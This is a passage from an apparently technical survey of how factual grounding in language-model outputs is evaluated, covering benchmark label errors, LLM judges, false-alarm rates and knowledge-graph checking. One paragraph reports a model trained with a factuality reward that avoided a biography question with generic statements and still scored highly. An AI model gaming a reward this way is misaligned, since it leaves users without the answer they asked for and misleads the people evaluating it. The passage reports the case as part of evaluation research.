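Zhang and colleagues also analysed two datasets in which people had labelled single sentences. They split each sentence into about five atomic claims and compared the minimum and mean of the claims' scores. The mean correlated better with the human labels for every model on both datasets. All five models rejected at least one claim in 13.9% of the "faithful" sentences in one dataset and 9.8% in the other. A reviewer checked ten of these sentences from each dataset and confirmed errors in four and five of them, respectively. One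 error was the claim that a resolution had passed unanimously, when the source recorded only "the ayes have it". If those proportions held throughout, about 5% of the "faithful" sentences would contain an error of this kind, but 20 checks are too few for a precise rate.

Human labels therefore hide local errors, whether or not averaging is the reason. When researchers rank detectors by their agreement with such labels, a detector scores lower for catching an error that the raters did not penalize. Researchers can avoid this by collecting a verdict on each claim and applying the strict rule themselves.

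### Wrong labels in benchmarks

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for wrong and ambiguous labels in 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks. Each example paired a document with a statement, and the original label recorded whether the document supported it. The search had three steps:

1. Four language models judged every statement and explained their verdicts. In 40% of the examples, at least one model disagreed with the original label.
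2. A fifth model checked whether the explanations were complete, logically coherent and sound. If an explanation passed all three checks, the example went to human reviewers. This left 344 examples.
3. Two of the paper's authors read each explanation and answered whether the reasoning was correct and whether anything about it was debatable. If both accepted the reasoning and found nothing debatable, they treated the original label as wrong. If both rejected it and found nothing debatable, they blamed the model. Everything else counted as ambiguous.

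The reviewers found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of the 1,749) and 159 ambiguous examples (9.1%), or about 16% together. They attributed the other 68 cases to model errors. Of the ambiguous examples, 38% were ambiguous mainly because the information in the document was incomplete or indirect, 30% because of wording, 20% because of background knowledge and 10% because of numerical precision.

Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the ranking of the nine systems compared. These were the top five, scored by macro F1, the average of the F₁ scores for "supported" and "not supported":

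| System | Score before | Rank before | Score after | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 |

MiniCheck is a small model trained to check statements against documents. It appeared to beat o1, a much larger general model from OpenAI, on the original labels, but trailed it by four points on the corrected ones. These systems are now old, but errors in the labels can still easily be larger than a gap of one or two points between models.

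Seo and colleagues also found that including nine worked examples in the prompt improved nearly every general model, raising o1's score to 88.7. MiniCheck did worst on statements that require several steps of reasoning. On CoverBench, which includes tables and other complex formats, it scored more than 15 points below o1. Training a different small model on artificial multi-step examples raised its overall score from 81.1 to 83.8.

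Using models to select the cases could well have biased the corrected labels. A label could change only if a model disputed it, and then only to that model's verdict. This favours systems that judge like the four selecting models, and it can't reveal errors that all four shared with the original raters. The researchers excluded those four models from the ranking but kept o1, which has the same developer as two of them. Some of MiniCheck's fall may be due to this selection, but we don't know how much. To measure the effect, reviewers could relabel a random sample that includes undisputed examples, without seeing any model's reasoning. The researchers say their preliminary experiments found few problems among the unreviewed examples.

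The selection probably also explains why o1 scored only 9.4 on the ambiguous examples while the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B scored 13.5. Every one of these examples was included because a strong model had rejected its label, so other strong models would tend to reject it too. Seo and colleagues suggest instead that the benchmarks had treated ambiguous cases differently. o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with each other on 85% of the clear examples but only 69% of the ambiguous ones, which is better evidence of real ambiguity because it doesn't depend on the original labels.

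The 16% figure doesn't carry over to the full benchmarks either, as the researchers stress, because they had already used a model to remove about 42% of the statements as unverifiable or ambiguous and had balanced the labels.

The corrections to AggreFact-CNN suggest that its raters were often too strict. "Supported" examples rose from 47 to 62, while "not supported" examples fell from 47 to 21. Zhang and colleagues found raters who were too lenient in the same benchmark. The two results are compatible because Zhang and colleagues manually reviewed only summaries labelled "faithful", so they could find only errors of leniency.

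### Marking the exact words

In some studies, raters highlight the words that are wrong. This gives developers more detail, but raters may agree far less. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) had 124 crowd workers check short advertising lines that a language model had written from hotel descriptions. Two workers read each line and marked anything that was incorrect, misleading or impossible to check against the description.

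The researchers report two measures of overlap. The "soft" measure counts a match when two workers' marks overlap at all. The "hard" measure also requires the same type of error. Neither requires the marks to begin and end at the same words. Suppose one worker marks four passages and another marks five, two pairs of marks overlap, and one of those pairs has the same error type. The soft F₁ is then 2 × 2 / (4 + 5), or about 0.44, and the hard F₁ is about 0.22.

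In the study, soft F₁ was 0.28 for shorter descriptions and 0.34 for longer ones, and hard F₁ was 0.11 and 0.20. These scores aren't comparable with kappa or alpha, because F₁ doesn't count correct lines that both workers leave unmarked as agreement. They still show that one worker's marks predict another's poorly.

Much of this disagreement came from mistakes. Only 24% of the workers passed both attention checks, one of which used an obviously invented view of the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. The overlap figures include marks from workers who failed a check. Specialists at the company reviewed 60 marks and found no error in 32 of them.

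### Expertise, long sources and fatigue

The specialists found more false alarms in the longer hotel descriptions. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers who couldn't find a detail quickly marked it as an error, even though the instructions encouraged them to use the browser's search function. Yet the workers' annotations overlapped more on the longer descriptions. Two people can overlook the same sentence and both mark a correct detail as wrong, so agreement alone doesn't show that they are right.

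Raters can agree closely even when the source is long. In *LongNovel* (2026), which tests detectors on summaries of novels, two language-processing researchers had to identify the faulty sentences and explain what was wrong. Their agreement ranged from 0.82 for errors about time to 1.00 for several types, including wrong numbers and invented events. Their expertise may have helped, but the hotel study used a different task and different kinds of error, so comparing the two studies can't isolate the effect of expertise.

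There is less evidence on fatigue. Glockner and colleagues limited each task to 20 consecutive sentences, partly to prevent fatigue, but they didn't compare this with longer tasks. Within that limit, the length of the evidence had no detectable effect on agreement, but we can't infer from this what happens after an hour of work or with a 50-page contract.

### When raters see a model's suggestion

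A model can save raters time by pointing to relevant passages or proposing a verdict. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, finding the evidence took raters the most time, so a tool highlighted parts of the document that seemed to match the selected sentence. The raters later rechecked the labels that conflicted with verdicts from five language models. Seo and colleagues showed their reviewers a model's full reasoning from the start.

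Neither study compared these raters with unaided raters, so the effect of the help on their verdicts is unknown. The two forms of help are likely to cause different errors. If a tool highlights the wrong passage, the rater may conclude too soon that the evidence is missing. A written argument can make a doubtful inference look sound, especially when the rater is asked whether the argument is correct.

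Zhang and colleagues hid the models' verdicts when they estimated how often the models were wrong. But for the disputed summaries, the reviewer had to label only the sentences that all five models had rejected, and so could infer the verdict on each one. Mixing in some accepted sentences would have prevented this. To measure the influence of suggestions, researchers could show raters suggestions for a random half of the items and compare their verdicts with labels from people who had never seen the suggestions.

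### What the remedies cost

Training raters mainly reduces mistakes. Glockner and colleagues gave workers a qualification quiz, reviewed their first 100 tasks, then checked samples of their later work, and paid them about $22 an hour. Agreement (alpha) was still only 0.49 because training doesn't make an ambiguous claim clear. Training can also raise agreement by teaching all raters the same convention about background knowledge, which readers outside the study may not share.

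Using several raters exposes disagreement, but each label adds to the cost. To save money, Glockner and colleagues collected two labels per passage and added three more only if one of the first two was "supports" or "refutes". They estimated that two "neutral" labels would wrongly suggest unanimity in 0.9% of cases overall, but in up to 20.9% of uncertain ones. Valjakka and colleagues had a second person label only 300 answers. This is cheaper and gives an estimate of reliability, but it doesn't correct the remaining labels.

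Merging several raters' labels into one hides their disagreement. In the data from Glockner and colleagues, a single label would discard 6.6% of the individual verdicts on passages that nobody had flagged as doubtful, and 33.1% on passages that at least one person had flagged. Publishing all the verdicts avoids this loss, but adding raters still won't help if they all miss the same sentence.

Letting raters label a claim "ambiguous" or "needs outside knowledge" preserves information that a yes/no verdict loses, but it takes extra time, particularly if raters must find a web page for each such claim. If the evaluator removes these claims before scoring a detector, the detector looks better than it is, because users will still encounter them. A fairer report would give the share of such claims and two scores, one counting them as supported and the other as unsupported.

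Adjudication, in which someone settles the disputed cases, can correct mistakes that a majority vote would keep, but it is slow. Each example took Seo and colleagues about four minutes, so two people would need roughly 46 hours of combined work for the 344 examples and 233 hours for all 1,749. The final label can also look as certain as one that everybody agreed on from the start. Keeping the original verdicts beside it lets later users see which cases were disputed.

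## Can a model take the human rater's place?

Human checking takes minutes per claim, so evaluators often use another model to compare the claim with the context. This may be an entailment model, a small checker trained for the task, or a general language model prompted to judge. Each takes a claim and a text and returns a verdict or a score. They differ in how much text they can read at once and in how an evaluator sets the standard for counting a claim as supported.

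### Entailment models and trained checkers

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates the probability that the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. If the first text is the context and the second is the claim, these outcomes mean that the claim is supported, contradicted or absent. The output doesn't include reasons. The model's standard of support comes from the labels in its training data, so an evaluator can't simply instruct it to allow a little background knowledge.

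Many of these models can read only a few hundred words at a time. AlignScore, which *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) describes, handles longer texts by splitting them:

1. It cuts the context into chunks of about 350 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the output into sentences.
2. A classifier scores every sentence against every chunk. With three labels, the score is the probability of "aligned" rather than "contradict" or "neutral".
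3. Each sentence keeps its highest score, and the final score is the average over the sentences.

For an output of n sentences, this is

score = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ p(aligned | chunk j, sentence i)

Taking the maximum works well if a single chunk contains all the evidence. If an article gives George Harrison's date of birth in its first chunk and the release date of *Wonderwall Music* in its fourth, neither chunk alone supports the claim that he was 25 when the album was released. The claim can then get a low score even though the article supports it. The maximum can also be too high. If an article reports 40 deaths in its first chunk and corrects the number to 12 in a later one, "40 people died" still gets a high score, because the correction doesn't lower the maximum.

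Like the mean of sentence labels, this average can hide a single invented sentence, so an evaluator who wants to find that sentence should keep the separate scores.

*MiniCheck* (2024) trains a small model to check each fact in a claim and to combine evidence spread over several sentences. The training examples, which GPT-4 constructed, contain realistic factual errors. The best version, with 770 million parameters, matched GPT-4's accuracy at one 400th of the cost. GPT-4 is no longer a demanding standard, but the saving still matters to anyone checking millions of claims. The training doesn't help if the checker isn't given the necessary sentences together.

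### LLM judges

An LLM judge receives the instructions, the claim and the context in a prompt, and writes a verdict, usually with a reason. Current models can read a long report at once, which avoids most of the problems caused by splitting it into chunks. The evaluator can also change the standard for judging claims by editing the prompt.

In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) published the prompts they used to check citations. With one of these prompts, the judge model checks whether the facts, numbers and dates in a claim appear in the cited page, whether they match, and whether anything contradicts them. It answers 1 for supported and 0 for "contradicted, missing, or unverifiable", so the score doesn't distinguish contradicted claims from absent ones. In their example, a report's claim that the Taylor series is a finite sum gets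 a 0 because the calculus textbook it cites defines the series as an infinite sum.

A second prompt is for checking whether the page is relevant, and the textbook passes. But it also mentions "supporting information", which overlaps with the first prompt. Six models that helped to label the data disagreed on relevance for 263 of 624 citations, most often when a page was on topic but contradicted the claim. They disagreed on factual support for only 115.

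The judge's verdict also depends on which part of the source it receives. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to answer 222 clinical questions from medical guidelines and attach a verbatim quotation to each claim. The judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, received only the question, the claim and its quotations. Claude Opus 5 supplied a verbatim quotation for 98% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37%. For example, one answer recommended low-dose aspirin "from 12 weeks' gestation", but the quotation gave the dose and not the 12 weeks.

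The researchers then had DeepSeek search for the missing details in the guideline sections that Claude had read. Counting the claims DeepSeek completed this way raised the share from 37% to 85%. Most of the shortfall therefore came from incomplete quotations rather than claims that the context didn't support. The researchers used a text match to confirm that the new passages were in the guidelines, but they describe no second check that the passages supported the claims, so the 85% is less certain.

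Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, had a similar problem with YouTube videos. Their judges read each video's transcript, title, description and upload date. They also gave one judge the video itself for 997 claims, about half of which had been labelled unsupported. That judge accepted 63% of the claims instead of the expected 50%. Some of the claims labelled unsupported had probably concerned details that appeared only on screen.

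### How closely do judges agree with people?

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), the automatic rater was VeriScore, which extracts claims from an answer and checks each against ten web search results. All four studies compared automatic verdicts with human labels, but their samples differ so much that the agreement figures aren't directly comparable:

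| Study | Sample | Class balance | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | 70 claims with quotations | Judge's verdicts: 30 fully supported, 30 partially, 10 neither | 91% and 89% with two annotators; kappa 0.86 and 0.81 |
| Leung and colleagues | 624 claims with citations | 18% supported | Kappa 0.58 to 0.70 for eight judges |
| Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello | 102 and 101 claims, one annotator each | About half accepted and half flagged by Gemini 3 Flash | 80% to 95% for three judges |
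| Amatya and colleagues | 203 claims on which two annotators agreed, from a sample of 300 | The 300 were balanced between accepted and rejected | 84%; kappa 0.65 |

The 84% for VeriScore covers only the claims on which the two annotators agreed, so it is not directly comparable with the 78% agreement between them. When Amatya and colleagues compared VeriScore with each annotator separately, agreement was 80% and 75%, about the same as between the annotators.

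Several judges were too strict. On the claims where the annotators agreed, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. Such errors can change a published score considerably. VeriScore accepted 35% of the claims in biographies by the untrained model. If the audit's percentages applied there, the true share of supported claims would be about 57% (0.35 × 0.97 + 0.65 × 0.35). This correction is rough because the audit mixed six models and two kinds of prompt. The annotators also labeled claims "unsupported" when the search results couldn't settle them, so a claim with a confirmed "unsupported" label isn't necessarily false.

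The clinical judge was also too strict. Both annotators agreed with all 30 of its "fully supported" verdicts, but one annotator considered 4 of the remaining 40 claims fully supported as well, and the other considered 6. Grok 4.1 Fast was an exception in the video study because it was more often too lenient. Compared with the first annotator, it missed 14 unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 6 supported ones.

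A single agreement score can hide such differences. On factual support, two of the judges tested by Leung and colleagues had almost the same kappa but made very different errors. The first error column below is from the paper, and the second follows from its F₁ scores and the share of supported claims:

| Judge | Kappa | Supported claims rejected | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.58 | 18% | about 14% |
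| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.59 | 47% | about 2% |

A hospital might prefer the second judge if staff could review everything it flagged. A developer comparing two systems would probably prefer the first, because the second rejects nearly half of the correctly cited claims. Price alone isn't enough to choose a judge either. The most expensive of the eight judges cost 49 times as much as the least expensive, but the uncertainty intervals for factual support overlapped for all eight.

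Rankings seem to survive a change of judge better than percentages do. Zhang, Chen and colleagues repeated their evaluation with two other judges. These are the shares of claims with a verbatim quotation that each judge considered fully supported, for three of the models:

| Answering model | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-5 mini | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 76% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74% | 68% | 54% |
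| Claude Opus 5 | 38% | 39% | 30% |

The top five models were in the same order under all three judges, even though Gemini's score varied by 20 points. An evaluator can therefore say with some confidence that one model did better than another, but should be careful with a statement such as "74% of its claims are supported".

### False alarms when unsupported claims are rare

The detector example under AUC showed how false alarms can outnumber correct flags when unsupported claims are rare. Good agreement on a balanced sample can hide this. Suppose a judge has 90% *sensitivity*, meaning that it flags 90% of unsupported claims, and 90% *specificity*, meaning that it accepts 90% of supported ones. If 5% of 1,000 claims are unsupported, the results are:

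| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Supported | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flags, or 32%, are correct. On a balanced sample of 500 supported and 500 unsupported claims, the same judge would make 450 correct flags and 50 false ones, so 90% of its flags would be correct. The judge agrees with the true labels 90% of the time in both cases, but a smaller share of its flags is correct in the first case because there are 19 times as many supported claims as unsupported ones.

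In general, if a share p of the claims is unsupported, the share of correct flags is

sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

At p = 0.05 and 90% sensitivity, a judge would need a specificity above 95% for half its flags to be correct. The two judges compared above have specificities well below this. If their error rates stayed the same at p = 0.05, about 20% of GPT-5.4 mini's flags and 10% of GPT-OSS-120B's would be correct.

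The judge can still save a lot of work. Someone who reviews the 140 flagged claims will find 45 of the 50 unsupported ones without reading the other 860. But the share of claims the judge flagged, 14%, overstates the model's error rate, which is 5%.

Whether a figure from a validation study applies to other claims depends on how the researchers drew the sample. If they chose claims by their true labels, sensitivity and specificity may apply to similar claims. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello instead drew about half their claims from those that Gemini 3 Flash had flagged and half from those it had accepted. The second annotator found 46 unsupported claims and 55 supported ones. Gemini had flagged all 46 unsupported claims and 5 of the supported ones. That is a false-alarm rate of 9% in this sample, but the rate may differ for claims that weren't selected by Gemini's verdicts.

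That rate can't hold in the full data, because Gemini flagged only 4% to 6% of all claims there. Flagged claims make up a much larger share of the sample, which inflates the apparent rate of false alarms. A more useful figure is the share of Gemini's flags that the annotator confirmed, which was 46 of 51, or 90%. So even when errors are rare, most flags can be correct if the judge has very high specificity, as Gemini apparently did by this annotator's standard.

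It is much harder to tell how many unsupported claims Gemini missed. The annotator found none among the 50 claims Gemini had accepted, but with a sample that small, up to about 6% of all accepted claims could still be unsupported. Since Gemini accepted at least 94% of the full data, it could have missed about as many unsupported claims as it flagged. Checking more of the accepted claims would give a more precise estimate.

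GPT-5.2 flagged two to three times as many claims as Gemini. It labelled most of them "overstated", meaning that they exaggerated the certainty or scope of what the video said. Some of these extra flags may be errors, but others reflect a stricter standard. The researchers built the annotators' samples around Gemini's verdicts, so the samples contain too few claims that GPT-5.2 flagged and Gemini accepted to show how many of the extra flags are errors.

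### When models help to make the labels

Researchers often use models to help produce the labels they score other models against. Leung and colleagues wrote a report on 25 topics and altered about 60% of its cited claims, for instance by changing a date or swapping cause and effect. Six models then judged every citation, and a human reviewer examined their verdicts and settled disagreements. All six models gave the same verdict on factual support for 509 of the 624 claims, and the reviewer confirmed those verdicts.

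As in the relabelling by Seo and colleagues, a mistake that all the models share can survive. If the reviewer here also misses it, the mistake becomes the correct answer, and a better judge loses a point for getting the claim right.

Two of the six models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.6, were also among the eight judges being scored. This gave them an advantage on the 509 unanimous claims, where the correct answer was the verdict they had already given. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall F₁ on factual support, 0.750 against 0.671 for GPT-5.4 mini. On the disputed claims, its F₁ was 0.672, against 0.780 for GPT-5.4 mini.

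The researchers argue that the overlap doesn't explain their findings, partly because they can compare the judges on the disputed cases, where a person decided the label. But those cases include only claims on which at least one of the six models disagreed with the others, so they tend to count against models from that group. Zhang, Chen and colleagues and Amatya and colleagues instead hid the automatic verdicts from their annotators, although the annotators in both studies were also authors.

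A judge may also favour answers by its own model family. In the clinical study, DeepSeek V4 Flash was both the main judge and one of the answering models, but the researchers found no evidence of favouritism in the support verdicts. DeepSeek rated 60% of its own cited claims as fully supported. The figure was 56% with GPT-5 mini as judge and 47% with Grok 4.3, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell by even more under the other judges. The researchers couldn't rule out an effect from earlier steps, because DeepSeek also retrieved the context and decided which sentences counted as claims.

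The problem can get worse when developers use a judge's score to train the model it evaluates. Amatya and colleagues retrained a model with FactGRPO, a method that rewards supported claims. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it had no information about him, then added general facts about garden designers. The response scored 0.93 for factuality and zero for relevance, but relevance counted for very little in the total reward.

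### FACTS and other grounding leaderboards

Public leaderboards for *grounding*, meaning whether a supplied text supports an answer, also rely on LLM judges. One of the best known is FACTS Grounding, which Google DeepMind (2024) launched with 1,719 examples. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a test of long answers that must follow both a document in the prompt and the user's instructions. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), inputs can be up to 32,000 tokens long, and the original judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

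The evaluation first checks whether a response addresses the request and then whether the document supports it. Without the first check, a model could score well by copying a safe but useless sentence. OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* notes the concern that a judge may give higher scores to models from its own family. Combining judges from three developers reduces the influence of any one judge's preference but doesn't remove mistakes that all three make.

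FACTS Grounding is now one of four tests in a larger suite, which also covers images, parametric knowledge and web search. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) explains that Kaggle, a data-science platform, runs the evaluations and keeps some prompts private so that developers can't tune their models to them. The main score is the average accuracy over the four tests. Gemini 3 Pro led at the suite's launch in December 2025 with 68.8, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro with 62.1 and GPT-5 with 61.8, according to The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth*.

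These scores can't be compared with the 83.6% that put Gemini 2.0 Flash first in December 2024, because that figure covered only grounding. Newer models have since replaced all of these models at the frontier, and the leaderboard remains open to new entries. The separate grounding score is the better measure of whether a context supports a model's claims, since a model can raise the overall average just by recalling more facts from its training.

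## How is a claim checked against a knowledge graph?

Looking a claim up in a knowledge graph usually tests whether it is true, not whether the context supports it. The lookup is quick and can return the exact fact that confirms the claim. The main difficulty is turning a sentence into something software can look up.

### One sentence, step by step

Suppose a model writes, "Shakespeare, who was born in 1564, wrote *Hamlet*", and an evaluator wants to check this against Wikidata, a public knowledge graph that volunteers edit. The software has five things to do:

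1. Extract the triples. The sentence contains two: (Shakespeare, born in, 1564) and (Shakespeare, wrote, *Hamlet*).
2. Link the entities. *Entity linking* means matching each name to the right node. "Hamlet" should lead to the play, which is item Q41567 in Wikidata, and not to one of the films based on it.
3. Map the wording to a relation. Wikidata records who wrote a work with a relation called "author", which runs from the work to the person. The second triple therefore becomes (*Hamlet*, author, William Shakespeare). "Born in" becomes "date of birth" here, but it would have to become "place of birth" if the sentence had said "born in Stratford".
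4. Query the graph.
5. Turn the result into a verdict.

In words, the query for the second triple is "Start at *Hamlet*, follow every edge labelled 'author', and list where the edges lead." If William Shakespeare is on the list, the graph confirms the claim. Programs usually send such queries in SPARQL, a language for searching graphs.

An ordinary database could store the same facts in a table:

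| Work number | Title | Kind | Author |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Hamlet | Play | William Shakespeare |
| 102 | Hamlet | Film | (empty) |
| 103 | Emma | Novel | Jane Austen |

The equivalent lookup finds the row with work number 101 and reads the "Author" column. In SQL, the standard language for databases, this is `SELECT author FROM works WHERE work_number = 101`. A search by title would return two rows, one without an author, so the software must determine which *Hamlet* the sentence refers to before checking the claim.

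A claim can receive one of three verdicts. It is *confirmed* if the graph contains the matching triple. It is *conflicting* if the graph contains a different value and the relation allows only one. For example, a person has one date of birth, so a claim that Shakespeare was born in 1574 conflicts with an entry of 1564. In all other cases the claim is *unverifiable*. A book can have two authors, so finding one in the graph doesn't rule out another, and a missing triple may only mean that nobody has added the fact.

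### Looking up 76 facts in Wikidata

Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2026), in *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, tried out this kind of direct lookup. They had GPT-4.1 write down facts about William Shakespeare, Jane Austen, Karl Marx and the Second World War in Prolog, a logic programming language. The model had no source text, so this was purely a test of truth. Prolog facts already have the form of triples, for example `written_by(hamlet, william_shakespeare)`, which made extraction easy. The software searched Wikidata for each name and then queried the relation. The results for 76 facts were:

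| Outcome | Facts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 36 | 47% |
| Linking failure | 26 | 34% |
| Not found in Wikidata | 13 | 17% |
| Relation the software couldn't handle | 1 | 1% |

The software originally reported the 26 "linking failures" as contradicted. When the researchers inspected them, they attributed 24 to the software looking up the wrong entity. For *Hamlet*, the search returned the 1948 film, so the check for Shakespeare as author failed. Anyone relying on the automatic verdicts would have concluded that GPT-4.1 got a third of its facts wrong.

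The paper reports a "corrected accuracy" of 96.8%, or 60 out of 62. It counts as correct the 36 confirmed facts and 24 of the 26 failures, which the researchers accepted after checking by hand, and it leaves out the other 14 facts. The figure estimates how often GPT-4.1 was right and is little guide to how well the checker worked. The checker confirmed fewer than half the facts on its own. Garrido-Merchán and Puente had separately checked 250 of GPT-4.1's facts on other topics by hand and found one error, so the lookup seems to have been the weak part.

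Its success varied by relation. It confirmed 20 of 21 birth and death years, 9 of 18 claims about who wrote a work, and 5 of 11 publication dates, where it confused different editions. It confirmed none of the nine claims about who influenced whom, because Wikidata records few such relations. These figures are only a rough guide, because the full breakdown adds up to 39 confirmed facts out of 67, which doesn't match the totals of 36 and 76.

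The researchers recommend a dedicated entity-linking model, which can use the surrounding words to choose between candidates. A simpler fix would be to check every item called "Hamlet" and accept the claim if any of them has Shakespeare as its author. That would have worked here, but it would make the checker too lenient, because when two people share a name, a false claim about one would pass if it were true of the other.

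An exact query also helps only if the graph contains the fact in the expected form. *Multi-Sourced, Multi-Agent Evidence Retrieval for Fact-Checking* (2026) says this is unrealistic to assume for claims about the world at large. Its system links the claim's entities to Wikidata, collects the edges around them, and has a language model discard the irrelevant ones. It then repeats this from the new nodes, so it has a small set of related facts to reason from even when no single edge matches the claim.

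### When no edge connects the two entities

Older methods for this situation use the shape of the graph. In *Computational Fact Checking from Knowledge Networks*, Ciampaglia, Shiralkar and colleagues (2015) built a graph of 3 million entities and about 23 million edges from Wikipedia's infoboxes, the panels of basic facts beside its articles. They expected the two entities in a true statement to be close together in the graph, even if the edge between them was missing.

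Counting steps is a poor way to measure closeness, because two people who have nothing to do with each other may both have an edge to "United States". The score therefore penalises paths through nodes with many connections. For a path through the nodes v₁, v₂, …, vₙ, it is

W = 1 / [1 + log k(v₂) + … + log k(vₙ₋₁)]

where k(v) is the number of statements in which node v takes part. The sum covers only the nodes between the two ends. The truth value of a claim is the highest W of any path between its subject and its object, and a direct edge gives 1.

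Suppose a single node lies between two people. It could be a small theatre company with 10 connections or a country with 100,000. With natural logarithms, the scores are:

- theatre company: 1 / (1 + log 10) = 1 / 3.30 ≈ 0.30
- country: 1 / (1 + log 100,000) = 1 / 12.51 ≈ 0.08

A longer path through two small companies would score 1 / (1 + 2.30 + 2.30), or about 0.18, which is still higher than the score of the path through the country. Using a different base for the logarithm changes the scores but not their order.

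The researchers tested this on films and their directors, US presidents and their spouses, and the capitals of US states and of countries. They paired every subject with every object, which produced false statements such as "Rome is the capital of India", and removed the edges that encoded the true answers. The AUC was 0.95 for films, 0.98 for presidents, 1.00 for state capitals and 0.95 for national capitals. The original article mistakenly gave 0.61 for state capitals, which Ciampaglia, Shiralkar and colleagues (2015) corrected in *Correction*.

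These false statements were easy to reject, since Rome has little to do with India. The test included no harder statements like "Milan is the capital of Italy" because every city in it was a capital. The method did much worse on statements from the text of Wikipedia about people's degrees and the institutions where they had studied or worked. The rank correlation between its scores and human ratings was only 0.17 for degrees and 0.09 for institutions.

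The formula also ignores the relation in the claim. "Barack Obama is Michelle Obama's father" would score 1, because the graph has an edge for their marriage. Ciampaglia and colleagues acknowledge that their version suits only the simplest relations, such as "is a", and can't handle negation.

*Finding Streams in Knowledge Graphs to Support Fact Checking* (2017) adapts the method so that the search favours edges whose relations are relevant to the one in the claim. It also proposes a second method, Knowledge Stream, which treats the graph as a network of pipes. Each path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, the least relevant triple on the path.

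### FAITH: from a medical answer to a score

Those methods start from a finished triple whose entities are already nodes in the graph. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents FAITH, a system that checks a language model's whole answer by first extracting triples from it and matching their entities to nodes.

FAITH uses the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which combines more than 200 medical vocabularies. The version in the study has 3.4 million concepts and over 23 million relationships. An answer goes through these stages:

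1. GPT-4o lists the medical entities in the answer and then the relationships between them, which gives a set of triples. The prompt includes five examples by clinicians. GPT-4o goes over the text several times to find claims it missed, and a further prompt tells it to re-examine its own claims with suspicion.
2. FAITH matches each entity to a UMLS concept number. "Haemoptysis" and "hemoptysis", two spellings of the term for coughing up blood, have the same number.
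3. It finds the shortest path in the graph between the two entities of each claim.
4. It scores the claim from the relations and nodes on that path.
5. It averages the scores of the claims to get a score for the answer.

If FAITH can't match an entity, it labels the claim unverifiable and leaves it out of the average. When six of an answer's ten claims are unverifiable, for example, FAITH scores the answer on the other four. A made-up drug usually has no UMLS entry, so claims about it wouldn't lower the score. Anyone who uses such a score should also report the share of claims it covers.

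### How FAITH scores a claim

The score has two parts. One measures how closely the relations on the path resemble the relation in the claim. An embedding model turns the name of each relation into a vector, and FAITH compares vectors by their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For a claim t with the relation r̂, and a path p with k entities and the relations r₁ to rₖ₋₁, the similarity is the average

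S(p, t) = [cos(r₁, r̂) + … + cos(rₖ₋₁, r̂)] / (k − 1)

The other part penalises long paths, paths through central nodes and paths with unrelated relations. The full score is

W(p, t) = S(p, t) / [ Σᵢ₌₂ᵏ⁻¹ exp(α PR(eᵢ)) / u(rᵢ₋₁, r̂) + 1 / u(rₖ₋₁, r̂) ]

Here PR(eᵢ) is the PageRank of the entity eᵢ, which measures how central the entity is in the graph. The constant α is 100. The function u measures how often two relations occur next to each other in the graph. The sum has one term for each node between the two ends, so each additional node makes the denominator larger and the score smaller. For a direct edge, the sum is empty and the score is S × u.

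As an invented example, take the claim "insulin treats blindness" and a graph that contains the path insulin → treats → diabetes → causes → blindness. Let the cosine with "treats" be 1 for the first relation and 0.4 for the second, so that S is 0.7. Let u be 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second. If diabetes has a PageRank close to zero, its exponential is about 1, and

W = 0.7 / (1/1 + 1/0.5) = 0.7 / 3 ≈ 0.23

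If diabetes were an extreme hub with a PageRank of 0.01, the exponential would be e, or about 2.72, and the score would fall to 0.7 / 4.72, or about 0.15.

Few nodes in UMLS can be that central. PageRank values conventionally add up to 1 across the graph, so with 3.4 million concepts the average is about 0.0000003. For an average node, the exponential is almost exactly 1. The penalty for generic nodes therefore affects only a few of the largest hubs, whereas in the formula by Ciampaglia and colleagues every additional connection increases the penalty.

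### Does the formula separate true claims from false ones?

Zhou and colleagues introduced the similarity term because you can't tell from a path's length what its edges mean. In their example, "indication" and "contraindication" can each link a drug directly to a disease, but the first means that the drug is a suitable treatment and the second that the patient shouldn't take it. They interpret positive scores as agreement with medical knowledge and negative scores as a sign of contradiction.

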